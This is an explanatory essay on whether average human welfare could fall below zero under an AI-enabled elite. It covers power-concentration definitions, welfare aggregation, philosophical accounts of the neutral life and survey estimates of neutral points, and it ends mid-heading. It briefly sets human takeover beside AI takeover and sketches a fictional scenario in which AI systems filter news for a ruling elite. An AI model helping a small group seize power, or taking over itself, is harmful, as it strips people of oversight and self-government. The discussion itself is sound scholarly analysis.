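# Could average human welfare fall below zero under an AI-enabled elite, and how would one find out?

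## What the claim says and how it can be read

Some people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could let a small group rule everyone else, perhaps for good, and that life for most of the ruled would then be worse than no life at all. This fear combines a forecast about power with a judgement about how lives would go under it. Much of the writing on the subject deals with the forecast, including who might take control, how they might do it, and how others might stop them. Losing all influence could leave nearly everyone wretched, but that needs a separate argument, which is easy to overlook because the two seem to go together. People who make this judgement can also mean quite different things by the same words.

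### Who the elite would be

An AI-enabled elite is a small group of people whose control of advanced AI lets them make all important decisions without needing others' work, votes or obedience. This would set them apart from past dictators, who depended on soldiers, taxpayers, officials and ambitious generals who could refuse them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has had to convince a great many others that it is good, or at least acceptable. A handful of people with a workforce of AI systems could do it without having to convince so many others.

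Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives a stricter definition with three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours treats permanence as a likely result of concentrated power, not as part of the definition. This difference matters for total welfare, because ten years of misery and ten thousand years of it can have the same average but very different totals.

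Neither definition mentions how well people live. This is an advantage, because if either one included misery, the claim would be true by definition.

80,000 Hours offers a fictional illustration. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex holds three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, and the executives of Apex and one other firm steer every major decision through AI systems that draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news. They could seize the council openly but don't need to. The story does not specify whether the average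 American of 2035 is miserable, bored, or better off than before.

### Welfare and how to add it up

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers often call this "wellbeing", and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains it as what is intrinsically good for someone, unlike wealth, which is good only as a means to something else. A life with zero welfare is neutral, neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a life with negative welfare is bad for that person. The next section covers what makes a life neutral, which is harder to define than it looks.

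Total welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare, with bad lives counted as negative. Average welfare is that total divided by the number of people. If *n* people have welfare *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ, then

total = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ, and average = total ÷ *n*.

Total welfare has long mattered in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes utilitarianism as the view that morality requires only that we maximize total welfare.

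Both figures describe a single world. Nobody knows which world an elite would produce, so an assessor also needs expected welfare: the welfare in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, then added up. With outcomes numbered 1 to *k*, probabilities *p* and averages *A*,

expected average = *p*₁*A*₁ + *p*₂*A*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*A*ₖ.

The expected total works the same way, with totals in place of averages.

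### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that life under an AI-enabled elite would be worse than nothing may mean any of these:

- Some people in such a world would have negative welfare.
- In one particular version of such a world, average welfare would be negative.
- Over all the ways such a world could turn out, weighted by probability, the expected average or the expected total would be negative.
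- Such a world would be worse than some alternative to it.

Ten people are enough to pull the claims apart. The numbers below are invented, and each is the welfare of one person.

| | Today | Mild elite rule | Harsh elite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler (1 person) | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Ordinary people (6 people) | 6 each | 2 each | −1 each |
| People the ruler persecutes (3 people) | 5 each | −4 each | −7 each |
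| Total | 58 | 9 | −18 |
| Average | 5.8 | 0.9 | −1.8 |

Under mild elite rule, three in ten people have lives that are bad for them, but average welfare is still above zero. So even a great many terrible lives would not be enough to show that the average is negative. Most people would probably agree that some lives in prisons and war zones are already that bad, without concluding that average human welfare is below zero.

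The same column shows why "much worse than today" does not imply "below zero". The average has dropped from 5.8 to 0.9, a loss of more than four-fifths, and six people in ten have lost most of what made their lives good. This is a disaster by any ordinary standard, but most people still have lives worth living, if only just. Much of what frightens people about elite rule (no vote, no bargaining power, a shrinking share of wealth) is evidence that welfare would fall, but welfare that starts high has to fall very far to drop below zero. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. Anyone who holds that lacking a real vote is enough to make a life bad overall must therefore hold that most people now alive have bad lives.

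The average can also mislead in the other direction. If the ruler under harsh rule had a welfare of 30 instead of 9, the average would rise to 0.3, though nine people in ten would still have bad lives. This problem nearly disappears with a realistic ratio of rulers to ruled. If a thousand people ruled eight billion, each ruler would need a welfare of about eight million to offset a welfare of -1 for everyone else. So the average under an elite is, for practical purposes, the average of the people it rules, unless the rulers can have lives of a kind no human has had or can enormously increase their own numbers.

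The expected average across possible worlds can have a different sign from the average in any one of them. Suppose mild rule has a probability of 80% and harsh rule 20%. The expected average is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.8, or 0.36, which is positive despite the 20% chance of a world where the average is negative. Now suppose mild rule has a probability of 99%, and the remaining 1% goes to a world of deliberate torture with an average of −100. The expected average is then about −0.11, even though the average life is good in by far the most likely outcome. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore reach different conclusions if one argues from what an elite would probably do and the other argues from expected welfare.

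Expected average welfare and expected total welfare can have opposite signs, although the average and total within a single world cannot. For example, if two outcomes are equally likely, one with a billion people at an average welfare of 2 and the other with ten billion at an average of −1, the expected average is 0.5 and the expected total is −4 billion.

Much of the published argument is that elite rule would be worse than some alternative, which is a different claim from average welfare falling below zero. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view in its title, partly because humans may be vengeful or sadistic in ways AI systems seem less likely to be. That ranking could hold with both futures above zero or both below, since ranking two worlds with the same number of people requires knowing only the difference in welfare between them, not where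 zero lies.

A future can be an existential catastrophe without average welfare falling below zero. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses philosopher Toby Ord's phrase "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" for a lasting global totalitarian regime. Ord counts this as an existential risk, alongside extinction, because future generations would lose the chance of a good future. A world where every life scored 1 but could have scored 50 would involve the same loss, even though nobody's welfare would be below zero. The zero point does matter when we compare a future with extinction. If no people live after extinction, and only people count, total welfare from then on is zero, so a future is worse than extinction on that measure exactly when its expected total is negative.

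### A comfortable person with no power

The numbers used so far were made up. To assign real ones, an assessor needs a view of what welfare is, and the hard case for any such view is someone who lives comfortably but has no say in how things are run. An example would be a woman in a world like the one Apex built. AI has taken her job, but she has a pleasant house, good medical care, close friends and more entertainment than she can use. She has no influence over the people in power, who could take all of this away at any time.

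Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three conditions that help describe her position. Domination is being subject to someone's illegitimate power; incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, including the ability to secure food, shelter and friendship; and disenfranchisement is losing influence over how civilisation develops. Bales is writing about AI systems that take power from all of humanity, but the terms also apply to a majority that loses power to a few people. The woman is disenfranchised, and she is dominated at least in the sense that her rulers could interfere with her at will, but she has kept most of her capacity to live well from day to day. Bales mostly sets aside the question of how bad each condition is, and the theories of welfare answer it differently.

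Philosophers usually divide these theories into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This classification has critics. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, for example, proposes a more expansive one. Survey researchers rely on a further idea, judged life satisfaction, which some philosophers regard as a kind of desire theory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, hedonism is the view that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the woman does well if her days are pleasant. Her lack of power lowers her welfare only through the feelings it causes, such as worry about the future, humiliation and perhaps boredom.

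On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. If she badly wants a say in how her country is run, she is worse off every year she goes without one, even if she votes in sham elections and believes they count. Her welfare rises if she stops caring, which is a problem for these theories when the rulers control the AI advisers that shape what she cares about. Some desire theorists respond by counting only the desires she would have if she were well informed and free of manipulation.

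If welfare means life satisfaction, her own judgment of her life as a whole determines her welfare. She might well give her life eight out of ten. But her judgment depends on what she compares her life with, and someone who has never heard of a freer society may be easy to satisfy.

Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. The woman has friends and is healthy, but she has little autonomy and no part in any decision that matters, and her claim to knowledge is doubtful if her rulers filter what she reads. She does worst on this family of theories, but lacking a good only means that it adds nothing to her welfare. Her welfare falls below zero only if subjection itself counts as a harm, and one large enough to outweigh friendship, health and pleasure together.

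A comfortable life without power is therefore hard to rate below zero on any of these views, though an objective list with severe enough weights could rate it that low, as could a view based on desires if the person had a strong and constantly frustrated desire for freedom. The case for a negative average depends much more on the possibility that people outside the elite would not be comfortable, because the elite treated them cruelly or let them go without.

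### If an elite rules, and whether one will

The claim concerns a conditional probability, the chance that average human welfare would be negative if an AI-enabled elite ruled. An unconditional probability draws on everything the forecaster now knows, without adding any supposition. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more (quoted on Econlib, 2008).

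Caplan's figure is for totalitarian government in general, not for AI-enabled elites, which need not be totalitarian. It also can't be used to infer how many lives under such a government would be worse than neutral. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of elite rule is 5% and the chance of a negative average given elite rule is 20%. The chance of both is then 1%. Deciding how much effort to spend on prevention requires that 1% and some idea of how bad the outcome would be, but the 20% is the relevant figure for whether elite rule would make the average life bad, however unlikely elite rule is.

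The condition, rule by an AI-enabled elite, can specify how the elite gained power or leave it open. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits, and Forethought makes a similar point about the "dark triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). If they are right, average welfare is more likely to be negative after a coup than after a slow drift of wealth towards a few owners, so an estimate for "elite rule" depends on how much weight the forecaster gives each route.

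### What an assessor has to decide

Whoever tests the claim has to make these decisions, each of which constrains the ones after it:

1. What kind of life counts as neutral, given a theory of welfare.
2. Where that neutral life falls on the scales researchers use for life satisfaction, health and income.
3. Whether to judge a world by its total, its average or some other sum, and whom to include.
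4. How much to infer from the reports of people who have lived under severe oppression, given that their rulers still needed them.
5. How an elite that needs nobody would treat everyone else.
6. Which outcomes to include in the expected value, how probable each one is given elite rule, and how good or bad.
7. Which alternative to set beside elite rule: extinction, a takeover by AI systems, or a world in which many people share power.

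## Deciding what counts as a life of zero welfare

Saying that average welfare is below zero could be uninformative unless the assessor can say which life counts as having zero welfare and why. Similarly, a town's average temperature might be −5 in Celsius and 23 in Fahrenheit, and the Celsius figure is negative only because that scale puts zero at the freezing point of water.

Both thermometers use interval scales, which let us compare differences but have arbitrary zeros. Weight is on a ratio scale, because zero kilograms means no weight. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, gives the example of four lives that score 10, 6, 5 and 3 on an interval scale of welfare. The gap between the first two is twice the gap between the last two, but we can't say that the first life is twice as good as the third. Nor can we say that any of the four is good, since all of them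 might be dreadful.

### Utility functions have no zero

Economists can already put numbers on outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive the numbers from choices under risk. Suppose a woman can rank any two gambles, her rankings never run in a circle, tiny changes in the odds never make her preferences jump, and mixing the same third prospect into two gambles never reverses her preference between them. Then we can give every outcome a number, *u*, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected *u*.

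Other numbers would do just as well. Multiply every *u* by a positive number *a*, add any number *b*, and the result describes the same choices:

*u*′ = *a* × *u* + *b*.

The expected *u*′ of a gamble is *a* times its expected *u*, plus *b*, so whichever gamble was ahead before is still ahead. But *b* can be as large as we like, which means it can turn any negative average positive. Here are invented numbers for ten people:

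| | *u* | *u* + 10 | 2*u* + 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life in a labour camp (3 people) | −6 | 4 | 8 |
| Ordinary life as a subject (6 people) | −1 | 9 | 18 |
| Life in the elite (1 person) | 4 | 14 | 28 |
| Average | −2 | 8 | 16 |

In every column, an ordinary subject's utility is halfway between those of the camp and the elite, so someone with these utilities would be indifferent between an ordinary subject's life for certain and a coin toss between the other two. You couldn't tell from her choices among these lives which column is right, even though the average is −2 in one and 16 in another.

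We could add dying tomorrow to the list of outcomes and set its utility at zero. That would give us a standard for whether it is worth continuing to live, which is different from a standard for whole lives. We can't set the zero for whole lives in the same way, because nobody has ever chosen between gambles in which one outcome was never having been born.

Averaging also requires a common scale, because a person's choices don't determine that person's *a* and *b*. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, sets a common zero by picking one kind of life, assuming that it would be equally good or bad for anyone who lived it, and scoring it zero for everybody, though the units must still match.

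The arbitrary *b* can also reverse a comparison of totals between two worlds with different numbers of people. Ten people at −2 have a total of −20 and five people at −3 have a total of −15, so the smaller group has the higher total. Adding 10 to every score changes the totals to 80 and 35, which gives the larger group the higher total. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, therefore looks for a definition of the neutral life that would turn an interval scale into a ratio scale. He uses a life's *valence* to mean whether it is good, bad or neutral for the person who lives it. He admits that a definition might pick out a zero without showing that it is any less arbitrary than the freezing point of water.

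### Better than never existing

Parfit answered that a good life is better than nothing and a bad one is worse than nothing. Brown finds this puzzling. If a chip shop has run out of ketchup and offers you vinegar, you might say that vinegar is better than nothing, meaning that chips with vinegar are better than plain chips. But when you take away a whole life, nothing is left to compare it with. The obvious alternative to use for the comparison is a world in which the person never exists, so a neutral life would be one that is no better or worse for her than never existing.

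The standard objection is that calling one world better for a woman than another means comparing her lives in the two, and in one of these worlds she never exists. Brown accepts this objection and points out that anyone who does so while keeping the definition must conclude that no life is good, bad or neutral.

His hard case is Annabelle, who has a wretched life and resents her parents for conceiving her when they could have foreseen it. It seems coherent to say that her life is bad but that creating her did not harm her, since she had no better life to lose. If "bad" just means "worse than never existing", then asking whether her life is bad is the same as asking whether creating her harmed her.

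Rabinowicz thinks a life can be compared with non-existence. On his view, "better for her" relates a person, her life and the state of affairs in which she doesn't exist. All three can exist as things to compare, provided that she does. It doesn't follow that non-existence would have been worse for her had she never lived, because she wouldn't have existed to be part of the comparison. He explains "better for her" in terms of what one ought to prefer for her sake, and says it isn't odd to wish, for someone's sake, that they had never been born. People who have read about a child born and starved in a prison camp will probably understand that wish. This account makes the comparison intelligible, but it doesn't give a method for finding the life at which the preference switches from living to non-existence, and Rabinowicz allows that there may be a range of such lives instead of a single level.

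### Equal amounts of good and bad

A more practical suggestion is that a neutral life contains as much good as bad. This suits hedonism. Brown tests it on a version of hedonism in which pain counts double, so a life with *x* units of pleasure and *y* units of pain has a value of *x* − 2*y*. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has a value of −4, and one with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain has a value of −3. The first life counts as good under the suggestion because it contains more pleasure than pain, and the second counts as bad, even though the first is worse.

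One could instead compare how good the pleasure is with how bad the pain is, rather than comparing their amounts. This requires knowing when some pleasure is "more good" than some pain is bad, which Brown compares to asking whether a brick is more hard than a pillow is soft. Answering "when a life containing both is good overall" would make the definition circular.

Using an empty life as the zero point avoids this problem. Someone who is in a coma from birth to death has no pleasure and no pain, so the value of that life is 0 − 2 × 0 = 0, and we can judge every other life against it. The life with 12 and 8 units is worse than the coma, so it is bad. Someone might object that a lifelong coma would itself be a bad life. She presumably believes that missing out on everything is bad for you. If so, she doesn't regard the life as empty, and she needs to explain how much missing out it contains.

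Neither approach works if the value of a life isn't made up of separable good and bad parts. MacLean remarks in *Longevity* that we wouldn't think a full life more valuable if the person had been spared one terrible toothache decades earlier. The problem matters more when judging a life under an elite. Friendship may be worth a great deal to a free woman and even more to a prisoner, so it is hard to give it a fixed value.

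### Sidgwick's test and Dasgupta's

We could look at whether people want their lives, instead of adding anything up. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick put zero at the point where a person is indifferent between going on living and dying. In *Birth and Death*, the economist Dasgupta says Sidgwick got this wrong, and prefers to ask whether we would create a person if we knew the life in store for her.

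They disagree about someone who is deeply miserable but carries on living. On Sidgwick's test, her welfare is positive. Dasgupta, in a manuscript that Cowie (2016) discusses in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, lists reasons she might carry on: religious prohibition, fear of dying, the feeling that she would be betraying family and friends, and an evolved resistance to suicide. None of these shows that her life is good for her. For the same reason, a low suicide rate under a dictatorship is weak evidence that its subjects live well. The philosopher Clark Wolf similarly argues that most people would see a strong reason not to conceive a child who would always be just well enough off to refrain from suicide. He asks about a child that someone else is thinking of having, so that the wish to be a parent doesn't affect the answer.

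Dasgupta thinks his test sets zero well above where most people expect, possibly far above a material standard of two dollars a day. Cowie doubts that the test identifies any particular zero point. Billions of very poor people choose to have children, and he thinks one can reasonably find this acceptable, even considering only the children's welfare, because the children will have a fairly ordinary share of the highs and lows of human life. Someone who focuses on the hunger and early deaths may reasonably disagree. Much depends on how one describes the life, what one compares it with, and which theory of welfare one holds, and if that theory already classifies the life as good or bad, the test adds nothing.

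Others disagree just as widely about where zero is. Cowie cites Nils Holtug, who believes his own life could be significantly worse and still be worth living, and Jesper Ryberg, who believes that a life only just worth living is not much different from a normal privileged one. If Ryberg is right, average welfare is already close to zero or below it, and almost any deterioration under an AI-enabled elite would leave it negative, whereas on Holtug's view it would have to fall much further. Cowie concludes that nobody knows whether a life that is only just good would be high or low by contemporary standards, and that "fairly minimal epistemic humility" requires us to admit it.

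That seems right for lives of poverty and subjection with some comforts, but it is less convincing for the extremes. Very few people would create a child for a life of continuous torture, or would hesitate, for the child's own sake, to create one for a life full of health, affection and freedom. An assessor can therefore use Dasgupta's test to sort the extreme cases, but should treat its result for the woman who is comfortable but powerless as almost worthless. Many people would recoil from creating her, some of them because her position is unjust and not because anything in her daily life is bad.

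### Broome's neutral level

John Broome defines the neutral level for existence as the level of lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse (Broome 2004, *The Neutral Level for Existence*). Because this definition is about the value of the world, it avoids comparing a life with its absence from the point of view of the person living it.

Many people feel that there should be a wide band of neutral welfare levels, since adding a moderately happy person to the world doesn't seem to make it better or worse. Rabinowicz points out a problem with this if "neutral" means that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without her. If lives at 2 and 5 are both neutral in this sense, the world where she has 2 and the world where she has 5 must be equally good. But the world where she has 5 is better for her and worse for nobody, so it must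 be better. Broome concludes that there is a single neutral level. Rabinowicz keeps the band by holding that the world with her is neither better nor worse than the world without her, nor exactly as good.

Using Broome's neutral level as zero has a drawback here, because a life can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better. Theories with a critical level can place the neutral level above a life that is barely good for its owner, and so count that life as a loss to the world. A negative average would then no longer mean that the average life was bad for the person living it, which is what people who fear elite rule usually have in mind. Rabinowicz argues that the neutral level can't lie below the point where a life stops being good for its owner, so an assessor who uses it as zero may count good lives as negative but would not count bad lives as positive.

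### Brown's definition, step by step

Brown's own proposal uses the fact that lives take time. He defines a *truncation* of a life as an exact copy of its beginning, up to some moment when the person dies. A woman who lives to 80 has truncations that end at age 60, at age 5, and at one second. Since time is continuous, there is no shortest truncation.

He then assumes that we can place all these lives and truncations on an interval scale of value, *v*, whose zero is arbitrary. Brown classes a life as good if it is constantly improving, meaning that every longer truncation of it is better than every shorter one. He classes it as bad if every longer truncation is worse, and as neutral if length makes no difference. He draws the lines this way because we want more of a good thing and less of a bad one.

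"Improving" has to be understood as a rise in the total welfare a life has accumulated. If a man lives in constant pain that fades a little each year, his life still gets steadily worse in Brown's sense, because every year adds more pain to the total.

Most lives go up and down, so the next step is to compare where a life ends with where it began. There is no first truncation to serve as the beginning, but we can take ever shorter ones and see what value they approach. Call this starting value *v*₀. A life is good if its final value is above *v*₀, bad if it is below, and neutral if it is the same. This disposes of the arbitrary constant from the utility table. If we add *b* to every value, then *v* and *v*₀ both rise by *b*, and the difference between them is unchanged:

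(*v* + *b*) − (*v*₀ + *b*) = *v* − *v*₀.

The definition fails if different lives have different starting values. If one life begins at 0 and climbs to 1, while another begins at 2 and stays there, then under the definition the first is good and the second is neutral, although the second is better. Brown proves that the problem is general. He imagines infinitely many possible lives, one at every integer, each with a value that doesn't change over time. Adding 1 to every value changes only the arbitrary zero, so it can't change any life's valence. But it also moves each life to the value its neighbour had and leaves the overall pattern the same, so each life must have the same valence as its neighbour. All the lives must therefore have the same valence. They can't all be neutral, since some are better than others, and they can't all be good or all be bad, because the values have no lower or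 upper limit and so zero can't lie below or above all of them.

His remedy is to assume *convergence*: as lives get shorter, their values approach one another. Lives of 80 years can differ vastly in value, lives of 80 seconds can't differ nearly so much, and in the limit they don't differ at all. Every life then has the same *v*₀. Brown also needs at least one possible life whose value never changes. Without one, every possible life might be an improving one, and any number at or below *v*₀ could serve as the zero. (If no such life exists, he suggests picking *v*₀ anyway, as the one candidate that stands out.)

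Convergence rules out some theories of welfare. One is the theory that a life's welfare is its average pleasure per year, since two lives of steady but unequal pleasure keep the same gap however short we make them. Brown doesn't much mind losing that theory, because it implies that prolonging a miserable life improves it so long as the misery to come is milder than the misery so far. A more troublesome example for elite rule is the belief that being born as someone else's subject makes a life worse from its first instant, whatever happens afterwards. Two newborns, one free and one not, would then differ in welfare after a nanosecond. People who believe this can't use Brown's zero, but it remains available to those who think subjection harms people through what it does to them year by year.

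### Thirty good years, then fifty bad ones

Suppose a man lives well until he is 30, when an elite takes power, and then lives under oppression until he dies at 80. If each good year adds 4 to his welfare and each oppressed year subtracts 2, the thirty good years add 120 and the fifty oppressed years subtract 100. His life as a whole then has a welfare of 20, so it is good overall despite the long bad period. If each oppressed year subtracted 3 instead, the loss would be 150 and his whole life would have a welfare of −30. His life would have zero welfare if each oppressed year subtracted 2.4.

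In the milder case, his life is worth starting but, from age 30, not worth continuing. Dasgupta's test and Sidgwick's would give opposite results for him even if everyone applied them perfectly. The reverse can happen to a woman born in a camp who loses 4 a year until her release at 30, then gains 2 a year for fifty years, and so ends up at −20. At 30 she has good reason to go on living, though her life as a whole is bad. Broome (2004), in *A Life Worth Living*, defines a separate neutral level for continuing a life as the welfare at a given time at which living longer is exactly as good for the person as not living longer.

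This doesn't imply that the man ought to die at 30. Other people may need him, and he doesn't know what the next fifty years will be like. The regime might fall, and the chance of good years later can make bad ones worth living through, although lock-in would remove most of that chance.

These cases also affect what "average welfare" refers to. Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, distinguishes lifetime wellbeing from temporal wellbeing, which is how well a life is going at a particular time. If everybody in the first generation were like this man, their average lifetime welfare would be 20, but their average welfare in each year of elite rule would be −2. Their grandchildren, born into the same conditions and living to 80, would have lifetimes worth −160. An assessor who averages the first generation's lifetimes credits the elite with thirty good years that it had nothing to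 do with. It is better to use yearly welfare or to count only people who live their whole lives under the elite.

### Is being alive good in itself?

The sums above leave out the value of simply being alive, which might matter. Thomas Nagel believed that if we set aside the good and bad elements of experience, what remains is "emphatically positive". If he is right and being alive is worth 3 a year, an oppressed year rises from −2 to +1. Such a bonus could lift an entire population above zero, as the *b* in a utility function can, but it would be a claim about welfare rather than a change of scale.

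Lee argues in *The Neutrality of Life* that no version of the bonus is acceptable. If it grows in proportion to the length of a life, an endless life of only neutral experience eventually becomes better than any finite life, however excellent. If the bonus is the same for every life, regardless of length, it must be large enough to outweigh the net badness of a mildly bad life of normal length, which Lee takes to be 73 years. But then a life lasting one minute could contain all that badness, making it about 38 million times as bad, moment for moment, as the mildly bad life, and still be worth living.

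One could try something in between, a bonus that grows with length but levels off. Lee writes it as

bonus = *c* × *t* ÷ (*t* + *n*),

where *t* is the length of the life in years, *c* is the maximum bonus and *n* is the number of years needed to earn half of it. A large *n* brings back the problem of the grey eternity, and a small *n* brings back the terrible minute. With *n* = 73, both appear in weaker forms. The endless grey life comes out slightly better than a good human life of 73 years, and a one-year life counts as worth living though it is nearly twice as bad, year for year, as the worst 73-year life that does.

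A defender of Nagel could reply that the bonus for being alive depends on the goods a life contains, so a life without goods gets none. Lee concedes that this reply avoids his examples, but objects that the value then seems to come from the goods and not from being alive. Even if the defender is right, the bonus would be close to zero in the cases people fear most under elite rule, such as that of a prisoner whose captors have taken away nearly everything good.

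### Benatar's case against every life

The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen describes this as an extreme version of the view that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting.

Benatar's main argument rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. On his view, pain is bad and pleasure is good, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody exists who is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing, because it avoids pain, and no disadvantage, because nobody is deprived of the missing pleasure. This holds even when the alternative is a life that is blissful apart from a single pinprick.

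He adds that lives are in any case much worse than people believe. We remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, we adapt to misfortune, and we judge ourselves against others who are no better off.

Sullivan-Bissett objects in *Better to Return Whence We Came* that the asymmetry counts against continuing lives as well as starting them. If absent pleasures are no loss and absent pains are a gain, ceasing to exist appears to be better than carrying on, and the distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing would disappear. Cowie's objection to Ryberg also applies to the argument from bias. Showing that most lives are bad on balance would require lifelong records of how intense people's good and bad experiences are and how long they last, and nobody has such records. The fact that people overrate their lives shows that their welfare is lower than they report,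 but not that it is below zero.

Benatar's conclusion would also make the claim about elites trivially true. If every life falls below zero, then average welfare is negative both under an elite and in the freest and richest country on earth. One could still ask how much worse an elite would make things, but whether the average is negative would no longer matter.

### Doing without the phrase

Fumagalli argues in *Eliminating 'life worth living'* (2017) that philosophers should drop the concept of a life worth living. His reasons are that its components are ambiguous, that the proposed criteria rest on unsupported assumptions about value and fail to pick out a precise set of lives, and that other concepts already serve any useful purpose it has. In a later paper, *A dissolution of the repugnant conclusion*, he argues that the same ambiguities hamper debates about the value of populations.

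The first complaint is easy to support. Smuts separates four tests that people have used: whether one should commit suicide, whether one would live the same life again, whether one would accept an extra life, and whether one would prefer never to have existed. The man with thirty good years and fifty bad ones might pass some of these and fail others. Bioethicists have similar worries. In *A critical view on using "life not worth living" in the bioethics of assisted reproduction*, Kandlbinder (2024) argues that an objective version of the idea is too unreliable to establish a moral duty in most decisions about which children to create.

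Much of this gives assessors good reason to say which test they mean whenever they use the phrase. They can instead say that a life has negative welfare for the person living it, and specify whether they mean a year, the remaining years or the whole life. But this wording still requires a zero point. Brown notes that if no definition suits our theory of welfare, we can treat valence as a basic notion that needs no definition, or look for a way of valuing populations that doesn't require a ratio scale. Someone who takes the second option can still say that elite rule would make people much worse off than they are today, but not that it would push their average welfare below zero.

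## Finding the zero point on survey, health and income scales

Most data on how people's lives are going come from scales that weren't designed to identify a neutral life. Someone who answers 0 on a life satisfaction survey is extremely dissatisfied, and someone with zero income has no money coming in, but we can't infer from either number whether that person's life is bad for them overall. To use such data, an assessor has to work out which score, state of health or level of consumption corresponds to zero welfare. Researchers have tried asking people directly, asking how much life they would give up to escape an illness, and working backwards from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The resulting estimates differ enough to change whether average welfare in a poor or unhappy population comes out positive or negative.

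### Asking people where zero is

*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates from five teams. Two come from a UK pilot run by Dupret, Plant and two colleagues and described in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023). The others come from Peasgood and colleagues (unpublished); IDinsight, which surveyed people in Ghana and Kenya in 2019; Moss, of the think tank Rethink Priorities; and Jamison and colleagues (forthcoming). Moss and Jamison used scales from 0 to 100, so Dupret and Plant converted their results.

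| Who asked | Question | Sample | Neutral point (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDinsight | At what point on a ladder is life worse than dying? | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | When is life no longer worth living? | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Peasgood and colleagues | Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Compare policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
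| Moss | At what level would you prefer being alive to being dead? | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Compare policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | Where do satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance? | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Moss | What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year? | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

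The average is 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. Neither figure deserves much trust, because the first mixes answers to quite different questions and Jamison's two estimates carry 88% of the weight in the second. The two highest estimates come from the only questions that don't mention death, non-existence or whether life is worth living. Leaving those two out, but keeping Peasgood's trade-offs, lowers the average to about 1.9.

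Some of the individual numbers are also questionable. Moss's scale ran from the worst pain, suffering and unhappiness to the best pleasure, positive experience and happiness, so respondents had to combine several things into one score. The UK Treasury's guidance on valuing wellbeing cites Peasgood's figure of 2, but Dupret and Plant advise against relying on it, partly because the paper is unavailable. Jamison's neutral points for dying and never existing differed by only 0.15, although philosophers distinguish sharply between the two.

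The German Socio-economic Panel (SOEP), a long-running household survey, may eventually provide a better estimate. In 2022 it asked people at what life satisfaction score they would rate their life as "not worth living". The online questionnaire gives the wording but no results, and the question isn't among the eight that Dupret and Plant had found by September 2026.

### Why one pilot gave both 1.26 and 5.30

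Samuelsson and colleagues recruited 128 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They asked everyone to imagine being equally satisfied and dissatisfied with life overall, and to say where that would put them on the scale. Almost 70% chose 5, the midpoint. They also asked 79 of the participants at what level their life would stop being worth living for them, ignoring any effects on other people. Nearly half chose 0 and another fifth chose 1.

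If welfare consisted only of life satisfaction, the two answers should match, because someone more dissatisfied than satisfied would have negative welfare, and more years like that would be bad for her. Samuelsson and colleagues suggest several reasons why the answers differ. People may care about something besides satisfaction, such as happiness, and expect to have some of it even in a life they are dissatisfied with. Or perhaps a life satisfaction theory should let people decide for themselves when life stops being worth living, just as it lets them decide what makes their lives go well.

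Other explanations would make 1.26 less informative. Respondents may have thought of their families despite being told to ignore them, imagined a bad spell instead of a whole future at that level, or felt it was wrong to call any life not worth living unless it was truly miserable. Dasgupta's reasons why miserable people carry on living could also lower the answers.

The question is hard to answer. In an earlier trial with 24 people, many gave very high neutral points and other answers that the researchers considered nonsensical, so they shortened and simplified the survey. The new answers looked much more reasonable to them. It is a little worrying to check the question this way, because nobody knows the right answer.

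The 5.30 is the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance, and the 1.26 concerns only whether to continue a life already under way, so it would be wrong to treat either as the neutral point for a whole life.

### Sixty units or a hundred and fifty

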